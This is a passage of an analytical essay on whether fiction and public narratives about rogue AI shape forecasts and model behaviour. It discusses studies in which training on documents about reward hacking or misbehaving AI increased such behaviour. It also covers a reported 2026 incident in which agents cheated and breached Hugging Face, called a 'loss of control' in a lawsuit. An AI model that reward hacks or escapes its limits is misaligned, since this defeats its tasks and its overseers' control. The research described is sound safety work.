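The Hugging Face attack is very weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because agents can misbehave even when progress is slow, and extremely fast progress wouldn't require any of them to misbehave. The attack also provides no measurement of returns to research or of bottlenecks, which matter much more for the curve.

If anything, poor control could slow progress. A single six-week delay would only move the curve by six weeks, but a mandatory six-week review before every doubling would have the same effect as the year-long experiment. Progress would stop following the simple hyperbola about twelve weeks before the predicted date, after multiplying by roughly 220. Companies could prevent this by skipping the reviews or having machines do them, but that would make control more doubtful.

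Capability and control also need separate evidence. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified it. If that holds up, it is one of the most important mathematical results in decades. But as Exame points out, it doesn't show whether the model is safe for other uses, and one result isn't enough to establish a growth rate.

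### Stories as training data

Stories could also affect AI more directly. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including a lot of fiction and argument about machines that turn on people. If a model learns from this writing how an AI is expected to behave, the stories could help cause the behavior they describe.

Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested parts of this idea in "Taken out of context" (2023) and found that a model can pick up a behaviour by reading about it. They trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The descriptions included no examples of Pangolin's answers, but a model asked to respond as Pangolin could still answer in German if its training had included many rewordings of the description.

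Anthropic tested something closer to the Frankenstein worry in "Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking" (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, as the agents did in July. Researchers wrote two sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Claude often reward hacks and the other claiming that it doesn't. Neither set demonstrated the behaviour. Models trained on the first set became more likely to reward hack. The training that companies normally give models before release then removed the most serious behaviour, though smaller effects sometimes remained.

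Cameron Tice and colleagues went further in "Alignment Pretraining" (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text described AI behaving badly or well. The models chose the bad option in test scenarios more often when they were trained on extra text about misbehaving AI. Adding text about well-behaved AI instead cut the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

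This is good evidence that writing about AI can change how a model behaves. It is much weaker evidence that novels do, because the researchers mostly used documents written for the purpose and added far more of them than a model would normally see. The models were also small, and they were choosing answers in test scenarios, which is different from actually breaking into a company.

Neither Greenblatt nor Cotra traces the July attack to fiction. The agents talked about "sacrificial" members who would help "the collective". This sounds like a science-fiction film, but people also talk this way about armies and sports teams. Training that rewards high scores is a simpler explanation for why agents cheat to get them.

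If stories do make models misbehave, the story would cause both the belief and some of the behaviour it predicts. This would be a problem for the debunking argument, which is that the story caused the belief but had no connection with whether it was true. The forecast would still need evidence, but its source would no longer be irrelevant.

Cegłowski's remedy in 2016 was "We need better scifi!" He meant it for people, because he believed that some Silicon Valley leaders had started to behave like the superintelligence they imagined. Tice's results suggest that better stories might also help make AI systems safer, though ordinary safety training and secure computers matter more.

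### Whether the story protects the companies

Heffernan and others also say that talk of rogue machines draws attention away from the harm AI companies do now. That criticism is separate from whether the forecast is true, because even a real danger can distract people from other problems.

Heffernan lists harms she thinks people overlook, including surveillance, biased data, copyright violation, disinformation, largely unseen human labour and the concentration of wealth and power. Cegłowski compares this neglect to the scientists of 1945 worrying so much about setting fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore asks who gave the robots so much power in the first place, a question that stories about a robot apocalypse tend to skip.

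Some evidence supports them. In May 2023 Altman and many others signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on the same scale as pandemics and nuclear war. The press covered it widely, and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that a speech to the European Parliament echoed it. Three weeks after the statement, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union the year before to keep its general-purpose systems out of the law's high-risk category. So a company can warn about human extinction and still resist rules for the products it sells. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it.

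Language can also hide who is responsible. A headline about agents that "went rogue" doesn't mention who built them, connected them to a network and gave them impossible tasks.

But evidence that companies benefit from the story doesn't show that the public forgets everything else. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this happens, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence made the participants who read them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were generally more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe.

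That is decent evidence against a simple trade-off in public opinion. It doesn't show what happens to politicians' time or research money, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry. To find out, someone would have to compare spending, legislation and enforcement before and after warnings about extinction became prominent, and separate the effect of the warnings from everything else that changed.

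The two concerns can also lead to the same remedies. Independent inspection, for example, could uncover both biased data and an agent that ignores its limits. Skidelsky worries about superintelligence for most of his lecture, then concludes that the threat today comes from the AI we already have or know how to make.

In 2026 an incident that sounded like science fiction brought more scrutiny to the company responsible. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on the claim yet, but the lawsuit raises Lepore's question about who gave the machines their power.
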